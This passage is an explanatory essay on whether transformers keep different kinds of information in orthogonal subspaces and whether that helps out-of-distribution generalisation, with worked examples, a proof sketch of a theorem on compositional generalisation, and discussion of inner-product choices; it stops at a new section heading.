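# Orthogonal subspaces in transformers and out-of-distribution generalisation

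## What does it mean to keep computations in separate subspaces?

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image) into a sequence of vectors and refines those vectors layer by layer. Each token's vector has to carry several kinds of information, such as which token it is, where it is in the sequence, what the earlier text has established and what is likely to come next. Researchers often find that different kinds of information lie along directions that are orthogonal (at right angles to each other) or nearly so. Some researchers suspect that this helps with out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, which means behaving correctly on inputs or tasks outside the training distribution.

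### How a layer reads and writes

A transformer first converts each token to a vector, called its embedding. Each layer then applies an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes both sublayers as reading from and writing to the vector at each position. A sublayer reads by multiplying the vector by a weight matrix, which picks up some directions and ignores others. It writes by multiplying its result by a second matrix and adding the product to the vector. This running vector, called the residual stream, is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Its value at one layer and one token position is a hidden state.

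Layers only add to the residual stream, so what one layer writes along a direction stays there until another writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such deletion in MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. They also noted that each attention head, one of the parallel units of an attention sublayer, uses only a small part of the stream. A head often works with 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands, so two heads can easily write to different parts of it and never interact. Dimensions are still scarce, because an MLP sublayer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

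Layer normalisation keeps even orthogonal subspaces from being completely isolated. Most transformers rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each sublayer, so a very large component in one subspace shrinks the sublayer's input from all the others.

A small experiment shows what a hidden state looks like as a sum. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer on sequences of rolls from loaded dice. Each sequence came from one die with its own six probabilities, and the model had to infer from the rolls which die it was. With enough context, the hidden state h came close to

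h ≈ μ + θ + ν

where μ is the average hidden state at that position, θ is a vector that depends only on the die, and ν is a vector that depends only on the latest roll. The authors call θ a task vector: a direction in hidden-state space that encodes which task the context calls for. At the last position of the sequence, the die and the latest roll left at most 2.5% of the variance unexplained at any layer. Of the part they did explain, the share that belonged to particular pairings of die and roll, which a plain sum cannot capture, never exceeded 1.3%. The sum is a less faithful description elsewhere. In a companion experiment with Markov chains, where the next token depends on the current one, that share rose to 51% in the last layer.

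### Directions, subspaces and overlap

Suppose a hidden state had three coordinates instead of thousands, with x and y running along the floor of a room and z pointing up. A direction is a line through the origin, such as the x-axis. A subspace is the set of all combinations of one or more directions, so the x and y axes span a two-dimensional subspace, the floor. Suppose also that the floor encodes the task, the vertical axis encodes the current token, and the hidden state is h = (2, 1, 2).

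Projecting h onto the floor removes its vertical part and leaves (2, 1, 0). The squared length of h is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 and the projection's is 5, so 56% of h's squared length lies in the task subspace and 44% on the token axis. A readout is a function, usually linear, that extracts one quantity from a hidden state. The readout for the first task coordinate takes the dot product of h with (1, 0, 0), which is 2. If a different token changes the third coordinate to −7, the readout still returns 2.

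That protection weakens as the angle between the two directions moves away from 90 degrees. The cosine of the angle is 0 when the directions are orthogonal and 1 or −1 when they lie on the same line. If the token direction tilted towards the x-axis, to (0.6, 0, 0.8), its cosine with that axis would be 0.6, and five units of token signal would add 3 to the task readout. This leakage is usually called interference. A later layer could still avoid it by reading along a line orthogonal to the tilted token direction, but it would then pick up only 80% of the task signal.

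Comparing two subspaces takes several angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions at right angles to those already chosen, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. Yan and colleagues measure overlap as the average of the squared cosines of these angles, which is 1 when the smaller subspace lies inside the larger and 0 when every direction in one is orthogonal to every direction in the other. Planes that are perpendicular in the everyday sense still overlap by this measure. A floor and a wall meet at a right angle but share the line where they meet, so their principal angles are 0° and 90° and their overlap is 0.5. That is the lowest overlap two planes can have in three dimensions, and fully orthogonal planes require at least four.

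A related measure, projection R², gives the share of a hidden state's variation that lies inside a given subspace. In their tests on language models, Yan and colleagues compute it as

R² = 1 − ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the mean hidden state over all prompts and ĥ is the point closest to h on the flat surface through the task vectors. A value of 1 places the hidden state on that surface, and a value near 0 means that the surface accounts for almost none of the variation. Slightly negative values can occur, because the surface need not pass through the mean.

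All these numbers are based on the ordinary way of measuring lengths and angles, but a model's outputs don't determine which way of measuring to use. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one can change the coordinates of the final hidden states and the output weights together without changing any predicted probability.

### How much overlap chance produces

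Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space usually overlap little, so a small overlap is not in itself a notable finding. If we rotate a d-dimensional space so that a fixed direction becomes the first axis, the squared cosine between that direction and a random unit vector is the square of the vector's first coordinate. The vector's d squared coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same expected value, so the expected squared cosine is 1/d. By the same argument, a k-dimensional subspace is expected to contain a fraction k/d of a random vector's squared length.

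| Dimensions d | Typical cosine of two random directions (1/√d) | Expected share in a 2-dimensional subspace | Expected share in a 10-dimensional subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 67% | – |
| 128 | 0.09 | 1.6% | 7.8% |
| 4096 | 0.016 | 0.05% | 0.24% |

The expected overlap between two random subspaces is the larger of their two dimensions divided by d. Yan and colleagues use small transformers with d = 128. For overlap with a two-dimensional task subspace, they give chance values of about 0.016 for a two-dimensional subspace and 0.05 to 0.08 for subspaces of seven to ten dimensions. They add that one cannot tell from an angle alone whether a subspace is learned or random. An overlap of 0.02 in such a model could equally mean that training separated the subspaces or that they are unrelated. Deciding between the two requires further evidence, such as whether the overlap was well above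 chance earlier in training and then fell.

According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), Park and colleagues reported in 2024 that concepts which can vary independently, such as gender and language, have orthogonal directions in a language model. Golechha and Nandi challenged this evidence later that year, observing that random concepts are also nearly orthogonal in spaces that large. Follow-up work found that whitening, a rescaling that evens out the variance across directions, can also bring random vectors closer to orthogonal.

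The formula 1/d can also err in the opposite direction and underestimate chance alignment, because it assumes that hidden states spread evenly over all dimensions. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that hidden states often crowd into a narrow cone and vary mostly along a few dominant directions, so that even unrelated texts get vectors with a high cosine. Suppose d is 4096, ten directions hold half of the variance in equal parts, and the other 4086 share the rest evenly. For vectors drawn from this distribution, the expected squared cosine is close to the sum of the squared variance shares, which is about 0.025. The typical cosine is then 0.16, ten times the value in the table. A cosine of 0.1 would look like strong alignment against the 1/d baseline, even though it is smaller than the typical cosine between these vectors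 by chance.

A fair baseline therefore has to match the covariance of the model's own hidden states, or use real inputs without the content in question. Yan and colleagues used real inputs for twelve pretrained language models. They projected hidden states from ordinary prose, which calls for none of the tasks under study, onto the task subspace. R² was close to zero for eleven models. It was 0.38 for Gemma-3-4B, because that model's hidden states have a large component in a common direction regardless of the input. An R² of 0.41 on unfamiliar tasks in that model therefore indicates little overlap, since it is only 0.03 above the baseline.

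The unevenness distorts some results more than others, and Bernas and colleagues note that some conclusions about it rest on fragile metrics. It hardly mattered in *Everyone Was Right* (2026), which measures how much of the vector component specific to a single word lies inside the subspace for parts of speech in two small language models. The share was about 0.5% in the smaller model and 0.6% in the larger, and rescaling every dimension to equal spread changed either share by no more than 0.05 percentage points.

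### Features as directions, and more features than dimensions

The search for orthogonal subspaces grew out of a 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues that the difference between the word vectors for "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if gender had its own direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues generalised this as the linear representation hypothesis, which states that a network represents each feature of its input as a direction, and that a hidden state is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes the hidden state as f(x) = Az(x), where the columns of the matrix A are the feature directions and z(x) lists their strengths, almost all of which are zero for any one input.

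Elhage and colleagues gave reasons to expect such a format. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step. They also suggested that separate directions may let a model generalise to inputs far from its training examples, which is where the question about OOD behaviour comes from. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, later proved, for a simplified model of language, that training on next-token prediction by gradient descent favours linear representations. Lee and colleagues caution that such proofs cover only the last layer, while most experiments are on the middle ones.

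The linear representation hypothesis also has more than one version. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. Counterexamples count against the strong version, since language models place the days of the week on a circle and the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral. The weak version is hard to refute. Whether a feature appears linear also depends on how it is defined. In a transformer trained on the board game Othello, Nanda and colleagues found that linear readouts identified the colour of each piece with only 62–75% accuracy, but identified whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent with 99% accuracy. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family whose members differ in which representations they count as the same. *How Many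 Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) splits it according to whether a layer only represents features linearly or the next layer can also retrieve them linearly. Any claim that two features occupy orthogonal directions therefore depends on these choices of feature, layer and model.

If every feature needed its own orthogonal direction, a model with d dimensions could hold at most d features. Networks can exceed this limit. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all active together, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. They call storing more features than there are dimensions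 superposition. Features stored this way interfere with each other. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, so a feature at full strength makes both its neighbours look about a third active. A nonlinear step that cuts small values to zero can filter out much of this interference if few features are active at once.

Features can share a high-dimensional space with much less interference than in the pentagon example, because the number of directions that fit into d dimensions with all pairwise cosines below some small limit grows exponentially with d. Crowding still causes some interference, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes with the interference matrix, a table of the dot products between feature directions. The off-diagonal entries are small when there are few features per dimension, and they grow as more features share the space.

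On this picture, a model would have no reason to reserve subspaces, since it could spread all its features across the whole space in non-orthogonal directions. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) explain why subspaces might form anyway. Many features exclude each other; for example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "a". Features that never occur together can share a subspace in superposition without much harm, but features that do occur together interfere unless their directions are orthogonal. Huang and Hahn tested this on a toy network with 12 dimensions and 40 features, split into two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time. After training, directions overlapped within each group but were orthogonal across groups, and each group occupied five dimensions. They then developed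 a method to find such partitions in real models without knowing the features beforehand. In models of about two billion parameters, they used it to find separate subspaces for facts stated in the prompt and facts learned in training. The toy result depends on an artificially clean grouping, and the features of natural language may not divide so cleanly.

### Kinds of out-of-distribution test

"Out of distribution" covers tests that make quite different demands on a model.

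A test of compositional generalisation presents a model with new combinations of familiar factors, where a factor is a part of what generates the data that can vary independently, such as colour or shape. For example, a model trained on red squares, red circles and blue squares is tested on a blue circle. Orthogonality could help here, because a colour readout that ignores shape should work on any shape. The test provides little evidence about how the model would handle colours absent from its training data.

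Other tests present a new task that the model must infer from its context. Yan and colleagues use dice that were not in the training set but were drawn from the same continuous distribution as the training dice, so any single sequence of rolls looks ordinary and only the task behind it is new. For pretrained language models, whose training data nobody can search completely, they use rules that are unlikely to occur as tasks in natural text, such as writing a word twice ("run" becomes "runrun"). It is a plausible guess that these rules are outside the training distribution. The difficulty in these tests is representing a task for which the model has no stored task vector.

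The third sort of test keeps the task the same but changes the statistics of the input, as with photographs in unfamiliar lighting, medical scans from another hospital, or text in another register. A model does well if its readouts do not depend on the directions along which the inputs have shifted. Orthogonality to those directions would help, but a model can keep two tasks, or colour and shape, in separate subspaces without having it. Success on one sort of test is therefore weak evidence about the others.

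### What the evidence has to keep apart

Papers on this subject tend to measure an angle, infer from it how a model works, and then infer from that why the model generalises. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

Two kinds of information are represented separately if they occupy subspaces that overlap no more than expected by chance. One can establish this from hidden states alone, given a suitable baseline.

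Computations on two kinds of information are separate if the steps that produce or use one do not depend on the other. Storing the information in orthogonal directions does not guarantee this. In the example of the room with three coordinates, a neuron that reads along (1, 0, 1) takes in both task and token, although their directions are orthogonal. Often the model has to combine them. In a Markov chain, the next token depends on both which chain is running and the current token, so some layer must use both, even if an earlier layer kept them apart. Computations can also be separate when the directions are not orthogonal, because two readouts can each cancel the other's signal. Evidence for separate computation has to come from the weights, which show what a later layer picks up from an earlier layer's output, or from interventions that remove one subspace and record which abilities get worse.

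The remaining claim is that keeping the subspaces separate causes a model to generalise. Even a perfect correlation between separation and generalisation would not prove this. When Yan and colleagues increased the number of training tasks, the overlap between unfamiliar and familiar tasks fell and the prediction of unfamiliar tasks improved, but greater variety in the training data might have caused each effect separately. They write that their near-orthogonal subspace does not amount to a mechanistic account of OOD generalisation, and that its orthogonality still lacks a theoretical explanation. A direct test would change the degree of separation while holding the training data fixed, and measure whether generalisation changes.

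## Why might orthogonality help a model generalise?

The usual argument begins with linear factorisation, which means that a hidden state is a sum of one vector per factor. For an image of a coloured shape, the hidden state would be h = u(colour) + v(shape). A linear readout of colour takes the dot product of h with a weight vector w and adds a constant. When the shape changes from square to circle, the output of the readout changes by

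w · (v(circle) − v(square))

which is zero if w is orthogonal to the difference between the two shape vectors. The readout then gives the same answer for a blue circle as for a blue square, even if the training data contained no blue circles.

For this to work, the network has to represent a blue circle as the sum of the blue vector and the circle vector it learned from other examples. Orthogonality doesn't guarantee this, and a network that has never processed a blue circle could produce some other hidden state. Training also has to find a readout vector w that ignores shape. If colour and shape vary along orthogonal directions, a w that points along the colour direction ignores shape automatically. Otherwise, w has to point in a different direction, and it is less clear that training will find that direction.

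### An example with four hidden states

A small example shows what training finds. Let two factors a and b take the values +1 and −1, and let the hidden state be

h = a·u + b·v

where u and v have length 1 and their cosine is ρ. The four combinations (a, b) are the corners of a rhombus, which is a square when ρ = 0. The task is to learn a from three corners and predict it at the fourth.

The maximum-margin classifier is a convenient stand-in for ordinary training. Its boundary is flat and lies as far as possible from the nearest training points on either side. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the standard method of reducing a model's error in small steps, approaches this boundary when it trains a linear classifier on separable data with the usual logistic loss. The classifier gives each point h a score w·h + c and predicts its class from the sign. By convention, w and c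 are scaled so that the nearest points, called support vectors, score exactly +1 and −1. Their distance from the boundary, the margin, is then 1/‖w‖.

Suppose that (+,+) is missing from the training data. The only training point with a = +1 is u − v, and the points with a = −1 are −u + v and −u − v. The boundary bisects the shortest line from u − v to the segment that joins the other two. Any point on that segment has the form −u + t·v, with t between −1 and 1, and its squared distance from u − v is

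‖2u − (1 + t)v‖² = 4 − 4(1 + t)ρ + (1 + t)²

This is smallest at 1 + t = 2ρ, provided that t stays within its range.

If ρ is negative, t would have to be below −1, so the nearest point is the end of the segment, −u − v. This gives w = u and c = ρ. The points u − v and −u − v score +1 and −1, and the third training point scores −1 + 2ρ, which is below −1. The missing corner scores u·(u + v) + ρ = 1 + 2ρ. When ρ is below −0.5, this score is negative and the prediction is wrong.

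If ρ is positive, the nearest point lies inside the segment, which gives w = (u − ρv)/(1 − ρ²) and c = 0. Then w·u = 1 and w·v = 0, so the score at every corner, including the missing one, is a. The classifier transfers perfectly, but its margin is √(1 − ρ²) instead of 1. At ρ = 0 the two solutions coincide.

Leaving out (+,−) instead amounts to replacing v with −v, which reverses the sign of ρ and swaps the two cases.

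| Cosine ρ | Score at (+,+) when it is missing | Score at (+,−) when it is missing | Margin in the case that scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 |
| −0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.60 |

Even where training fails, some classifier gets all four corners right. At ρ = −0.8, the weights (u − ρv)/(1 − ρ²) do so with a margin of 0.6. On the three training corners, however, w = u has a larger margin of 1, so training arrives at w = u instead. The score then includes the term ρb, which depends on factor b. The constant c cancels this term when b = −1, as in the only training example with a = +1, but doubles it when b = +1.

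It matters which corner is missing unless the cosine ρ is 0. The predictions are still correct if ρ is strictly between −0.5 and 0.5, because the score then has the right sign at every corner. That range narrows if b has a longer vector than a. If v is β times as long as u, the score at (+,+) for negative ρ becomes 1 + 2βρ, so with β = 5 a cosine of −0.1 brings it to zero. A factor with a weak signal therefore needs to be closer to orthogonal to the strong ones.

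### Is linear independence enough?

The main objection to the argument is that a readout can avoid interference without orthogonal directions. Linear independence is enough, meaning that no factor's direction is a linear combination of the others. Any two directions that are not parallel meet this condition. For example, the weights (u − ρv)/(1 − ρ²) recover a exactly at every corner for any ρ other than 1 or −1.

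The objection is correct about what is possible, but it leaves out noise, meaning any variation in the hidden state that the sum of factor vectors does not describe. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the readout's output has noise with standard deviation σ‖w‖. The interference-free readout has norm 1/√(1 − ρ²), so it amplifies noise by a factor of 2.3 when the cosine ρ is 0.9, 1.15 when it is 0.5, and 1.005 when it is 0.1. With two factors, then, avoiding nearly parallel directions reduces noise substantially, but reducing the cosine from 0.1 to zero makes almost no difference.

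Small overlaps can add up when there are many factors. In a 128-dimensional space with 97 factors in random directions, the typical cosine between two directions is only 0.09. But for any one factor, the other 96 directions span three quarters of the dimensions, so their span contains about three quarters of the squared length of that factor's direction. A readout that avoids interference from the other factors can use only the remaining quarter, so it needs a norm of about 2, compared with 1 if the directions were orthogonal. How easily a factor can be isolated therefore depends on the overlap between its direction and the span of all the others, which can be large even when every pairwise cosine is small.

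The other reply to the objection, shown in the worked example, is that training may not find a suitable readout even if one exists. The failure at ρ = −0.8 came from the correlation between a and b in the training set and a learning rule that favours large margins, not from noise.

### When orthogonality becomes necessary

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) turn this second reply into a theorem in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They take an encoder (the network that maps an image to a vector) as given and ask what structure its vectors must have for linear readouts trained on some combinations of factor values to work on all combinations.

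They impose three requirements. Divisibility means that, for every combination, some point in the space receives exactly those labels from the readouts. Transferability means that readouts trained on any permitted training set label every combination correctly, which implies divisibility. Stability means that the predicted probabilities for an input are the same whichever permitted set the readouts were trained on.

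The theorem concerns k factors with two values each, which give 2ᵏ combinations. It covers two rules for which training sets are permitted. Under the first, a training set is any 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. Under the second, it is one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single factor. With ten factors, a training set therefore contains 513 or 11 of the 1,024 combinations. With two factors, both rules permit any three of the four combinations, as in the worked example. If linear readouts trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss meet all three requirements, the encoder's vectors must be exact sums of one vector per factor. The change from switching one factor must also be orthogonal to the change from switching any other.

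In the worked example, the orthogonality comes from requiring stability. Transferability alone allows considerable overlap, since every classifier transferred as long as ρ lay strictly between −0.5 and 0.5. But at ρ = −0.2, a classifier trained without (+,+) gives that corner a score of 0.6, while one trained without (+,−) gives the same corner a score of 1. The two predicted probabilities agree only at ρ = 0.

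#### The proof

The first step is to show that the score for one factor does not depend on the others. Stability means that every permitted training set gives the same classifier for factor i, with weights wᵢ. For any combination, there is a permitted training set in which it is the only point with its value of factor i. A maximum-margin boundary has at least one support vector on each side, so this point must be a support vector, and its score is exactly +1 or −1. Since the classifier is the same for every training set, the score for factor i is +1 or −1 at every combination, and it does not change when other factors change.

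The second step uses the geometry of the margin. Let z be one of the encoder's vectors and z′ the one that differs from it only in factor i. The shortest line between the two sides of the boundary always runs along wᵢ and has length 2/‖wᵢ‖. When z′ is the lone point, this line leads from z′ to a point y, which is a weighted average of training points on the side of z. When z is the lone point, it leads from z to a point y′ on the side of z′. The lines have the same length and opposite directions, so

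y − z′ = z − y′, or y + y′ = z + z′

We can apply the score for another factor j to this equation. The vectors z and z′ have the same value of j, so both score, say, +1, and the scores of y and y′ must also add up to 2. No combination scores more than 1, so y and y′ must each score 1. A weighted average can reach 1 only if every point in it has that value of j. This holds for every j other than i, so z is the only point left in the average y.

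Switching factor i therefore always moves the vector by 2wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖², in one direction or the other, so the representation factorises linearly. Switching factor j moves the vector along wⱼ and leaves the score for factor i unchanged, so wᵢ·wⱼ = 0 and the two directions are orthogonal.

Uselis and colleagues write out their proof for the small training sets, and their second step uses a slightly different calculation. The version above also covers the large training sets, because one of the permitted sets of size 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 has a single point on one side and all the combinations on the other.

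#### The converse, and how many dimensions it takes

The converse also holds. If the vectors are sums of one vector per factor and the factors are orthogonal, either kind of training set produces readouts that transfer and are stable. Subtracting any weighted average of points on one side of the boundary for factor i from any weighted average of points on the other gives the change due to factor i plus some combination of the changes due to other factors. Those other changes are orthogonal to the change due to factor i, so by Pythagoras' theorem they can only make the difference longer. The shortest line between the two sides therefore joins two points that differ only in factor i, and it is the same vector for every such pair.

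A training set only has to contain one such pair for each factor i. The small sets contain these pairs by design. The large sets must contain them because the 2ᵏ combinations form 2ᵏ⁻¹ pairs that differ only in factor i, so any 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations include both members of at least one pair.

Uselis and colleagues also prove that the vectors need at least k dimensions for k factors, however many values each factor has. Each two-valued factor contributes one flat boundary, and the k boundaries must divide the space into at least 2ᵏ regions, which is impossible in fewer than k dimensions. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three factors require eight.

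This bound is compatible with superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Superposition works because only a few features are active at a time, while the bound assumes that every combination can occur. The bound is also a minimum, and some kinds of readout need more dimensions. If each readout has to give one fixed score to matching inputs and another fixed score to all others, k factors with n values each need at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions. For ten factors with ten values each, that raises the minimum from 10 to 91.

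#### Limits of the theorem

The proof covers only factors with two values. For factors with more values, Uselis and colleagues test the natural extension of the same structure but do not prove it necessary. Their analysis of that case also partly supports the objection from linear independence. If the vectors are sums but the factors are not orthogonal, ordinary training can fail, but one can still construct working classifiers by first solving for the factor vectors. With six factors of ten values each, 55 suitably chosen combinations out of a million determine those vectors, apart from constant shifts that don't change the sums. Orthogonality is therefore necessary for a particular way of learning readouts, but a procedure designed to recover the factors could work without it.

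The theorem also assumes that the encoder stays fixed while the readouts are retrained on different combinations. A real encoder is usually trained once, on one dataset, and combinations missing from that dataset can affect the encoder itself. The readouts must also be linear. Uselis and colleagues count nonlinear layers as part of the encoder, so the result applies to the vectors that reach the last linear layer. It does not directly constrain a hidden state in the middle of a transformer, where many nonlinear steps follow.

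Exact stability is the most demanding assumption. Gradient descent on the logistic loss keeps lengthening w for as long as it runs, so comparing two trained classifiers requires scaling them to a common convention. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation. They construct vectors in two and three dimensions that are not sums of factor vectors, but from which linear readouts still identify two factors perfectly. In one of these constructions, the best-fitting sum of factor vectors accounts for only 32% of the variance. A model can therefore get every new combination right without the predicted geometry if its confidence may change after retraining. They found that pretrained vision encoders have this geometry only in part.

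Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only identifying factors one at a time, not tasks that depend on how factors combine. In the worked example, no linear readout can tell whether a and b are equal, whatever the angle between u and v. The hidden states for (+,+) and (−,−) add up to zero, and so do those for (+,−) and (−,+). The two pairs of scores therefore have the same sum, so one pair cannot be both positive while the other is both negative. A task of this kind needs a nonlinear step that uses both factors.

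### Orthogonal according to which inner product?

A change of coordinates can create or destroy orthogonality without affecting what a network computes. Let an invertible matrix A turn every hidden state h into Ah, and let the transpose of its inverse turn every readout w into A⁻ᵀw. Then

(A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = w·h

so every readout returns what it did before. The cosine between Au and Av, however, can be anything strictly between −1 and 1, depending on the choice of A, provided that u and v were not parallel to begin with. If the weights before and after a hidden state can absorb A and its inverse, two networks can compute the same function while one has orthogonal factors and the other does not.

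*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* sorts common measurements by which changes of basis preserve them. Any invertible change preserves linear independence, the dimension of a subspace and the dimension of the intersection of two subspaces. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve cosines and principal angles. A change of basis can therefore alter whether the factors are orthogonal, but not whether an interference-free readout exists.

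How much this matters depends on where in the network one measures. Coordinates can be changed freely inside an attention head as well as at the final hidden states. A head computes its attention weights from dot products between a query vector and a set of key vectors. Multiplying the head's query matrix by an invertible matrix Λ and its key matrix by Λ⁻ᵀ leaves those dot products unchanged but can change the angles between keys. The paper's example is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them. KeyDiff could therefore discard different tokens in two models that compute exactly the same function.

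The same change to queries and keys does not alter the residual stream, so it does not affect angles measured there. Layer normalisation also helps protect those angles, because it divides each hidden state by a quantity based on its Euclidean length. An arbitrary A would change those lengths unevenly and so change what the model computes, whereas a rotation can preserve both lengths and angles.

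Training can also make the choice of coordinates matter. In the worked example, the maximum margin is a distance, so it depends on the coordinates in which the classifier is trained. At ρ = −0.8, the classifier trained without (+,+) scored that corner at −0.6. If a matrix A first maps u and v to orthogonal unit vectors, the classifier trained on the same three corners scores it at 1. After training, changing the coordinates of the hidden state and the readout together does not change the classifier's predictions. The angle between factors can therefore help explain which readouts training finds, but it cannot by itself explain why a finished readout works on new inputs.

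*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* accepts that training produces one particular set of weights with a definite geometry, even if other weights would compute the same function. But it argues that attributing this geometry to more than a single trained network requires showing that it recurs across random initialisations and training runs.

#### The causal inner product

Another response is to choose an inner product that reflects meaning. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) ask what cosine similarity and projection should mean for a language model. Their answer relies on causally separable concepts, which can vary independently. Gender and language are an example, because "king" can become "queen" or "roi" (French for king), and making one change still allows the other. Their poster, *Linear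 Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, defines a causal inner product as one that gives zero for any two causally separable concepts.

To use this definition, one needs a formula. A language model has an output vector for each token in its vocabulary, usually called an unembedding vector, and scores a possible next token by the dot product of that vector with the final hidden state. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) gives the causal inner product of two directions u and v as

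⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

where Σ describes how the unembedding vectors vary across the vocabulary. Park and colleagues use their covariance. According to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), the formula is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors, which means multiplying each by Σ^(−1/2), and then taking ordinary dot products.

In the worked example, if all four corners are equally common, their covariance is Σ = uuᵀ + vvᵀ, and uᵀΣ⁻¹v is zero for every ρ strictly between −1 and 1. The formula therefore makes two independent factors orthogonal even if their vectors are almost parallel. But if (+,+) is missing, a and b are correlated in the data, and the formula gives u and v a cosine of 0.5. So which directions come out orthogonal depends on how the concepts are distributed over the vocabulary. For example, if French words were more often masculine than English ones, the directions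 for gender and language would tilt towards or away from each other.

The rescaling can be substantial. *Concepts Whisper* reports that in all 17 models it examined, concept directions tend to lie away from the directions in which the unembedding vectors vary most. The factor Σ⁻¹ magnifies the low-variance directions, where those concepts mostly lie, relative to the rest.

It is hard to tell whether the resulting orthogonality reveals anything about the concepts. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha and colleagues argue that the geometry reported by Park's group appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. This weakens a common interpretation, used in *When Language Representations Interact*, that values near zero suggest two concepts are approximately separable and larger values suggest some remaining association. If unrelated or random concepts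 also give values near zero, only the larger values are informative.

I think the causal inner product is best understood as a proposal about which coordinates to use. In those coordinates, separable concepts are orthogonal partly by definition, so their orthogonality is not independent evidence that a model's internal organisation helps it generalise.

### How training could produce orthogonal directions

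Unrelated concepts are often nearly orthogonal even under the ordinary dot product, and Jiang and colleagues offer an explanation. In their simplified model of language, each word corresponds to a list of yes-or-no concepts, and each context fixes some of these concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so either "king" or "queen" can follow. Training assigns a vector f to every context and a vector g to every word, and the dot products f·g determine the probability of each next word.

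If two concepts, i and j, are statistically independent, learning the value of j should not change the odds of i. For two words that differ only in concept i, the log odds are f·(g₁ − g₀), where f is the vector for the context and g₁ and g₀ are the vectors for the words. So if the model has learned the correct probabilities, adding information about j to the context can change f only in a direction orthogonal to g₁ − g₀.

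This first result is about a context direction and a word direction. It does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because any change of coordinates that preserves the predictions affects f and g in ways that cancel out. Concluding that the word directions for i and j are orthogonal to each other also requires each concept's context direction to line up with its word direction, and whether they line up does depend on the coordinates.

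Gradient descent can bring about this alignment. When a context makes it certain that a concept is present, every word without that concept has probability zero. The model can approach zero only by continuing to increase the difference between the corresponding dot products. Jiang and colleagues show that this part of training resembles the classification problem in the worked example, with an exponential loss in place of the logistic one. If the context vectors are fixed, gradient descent again tends towards the maximum-margin direction, and the word differences for a given concept all end up parallel. If both sets of vectors are trained together, starting from orthogonal vectors of equal length, the context and word directions also align. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly meet that starting condition. Gradient descent therefore gives the ordinary dot product a special status.

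Jiang and colleagues tested the account in simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly generated dependencies between them. After training, the average cosine between context and word directions for the same concept was between 0.97 and 0.99. They also examined LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, using 27 concepts from Park and colleagues. Word differences for the same concept were partly aligned, though less than in the simulations, and those for different concepts were almost orthogonal. Jiang and colleagues note that real models may violate the assumptions of their theorem, for instance because context and word directions match only imperfectly.

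In the simulations, the directions of different concepts were also nearly orthogonal when the concepts depended on each other, given enough dimensions, which the theorem does not predict. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this comes from the length of the vectors. Training makes the dot product between matching context and word directions very large, which requires long vectors, while the dot products between different concepts stay moderate. Dividing a moderate dot product by two large lengths gives a cosine close to zero. If this explanation is right, a small cosine between two concepts is not a sign that they are independent in the data.

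This also doesn't show that orthogonality arose because it helps with new inputs. The orthogonality theorem assumes that training covers every combination of concepts and every context, so no unfamiliar combinations are left to generalise to. Training can therefore produce the geometry that Uselis and colleagues derive from stable generalisation even when the task doesn't require generalisation.

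## Do transformers separate the independent parts of their data?

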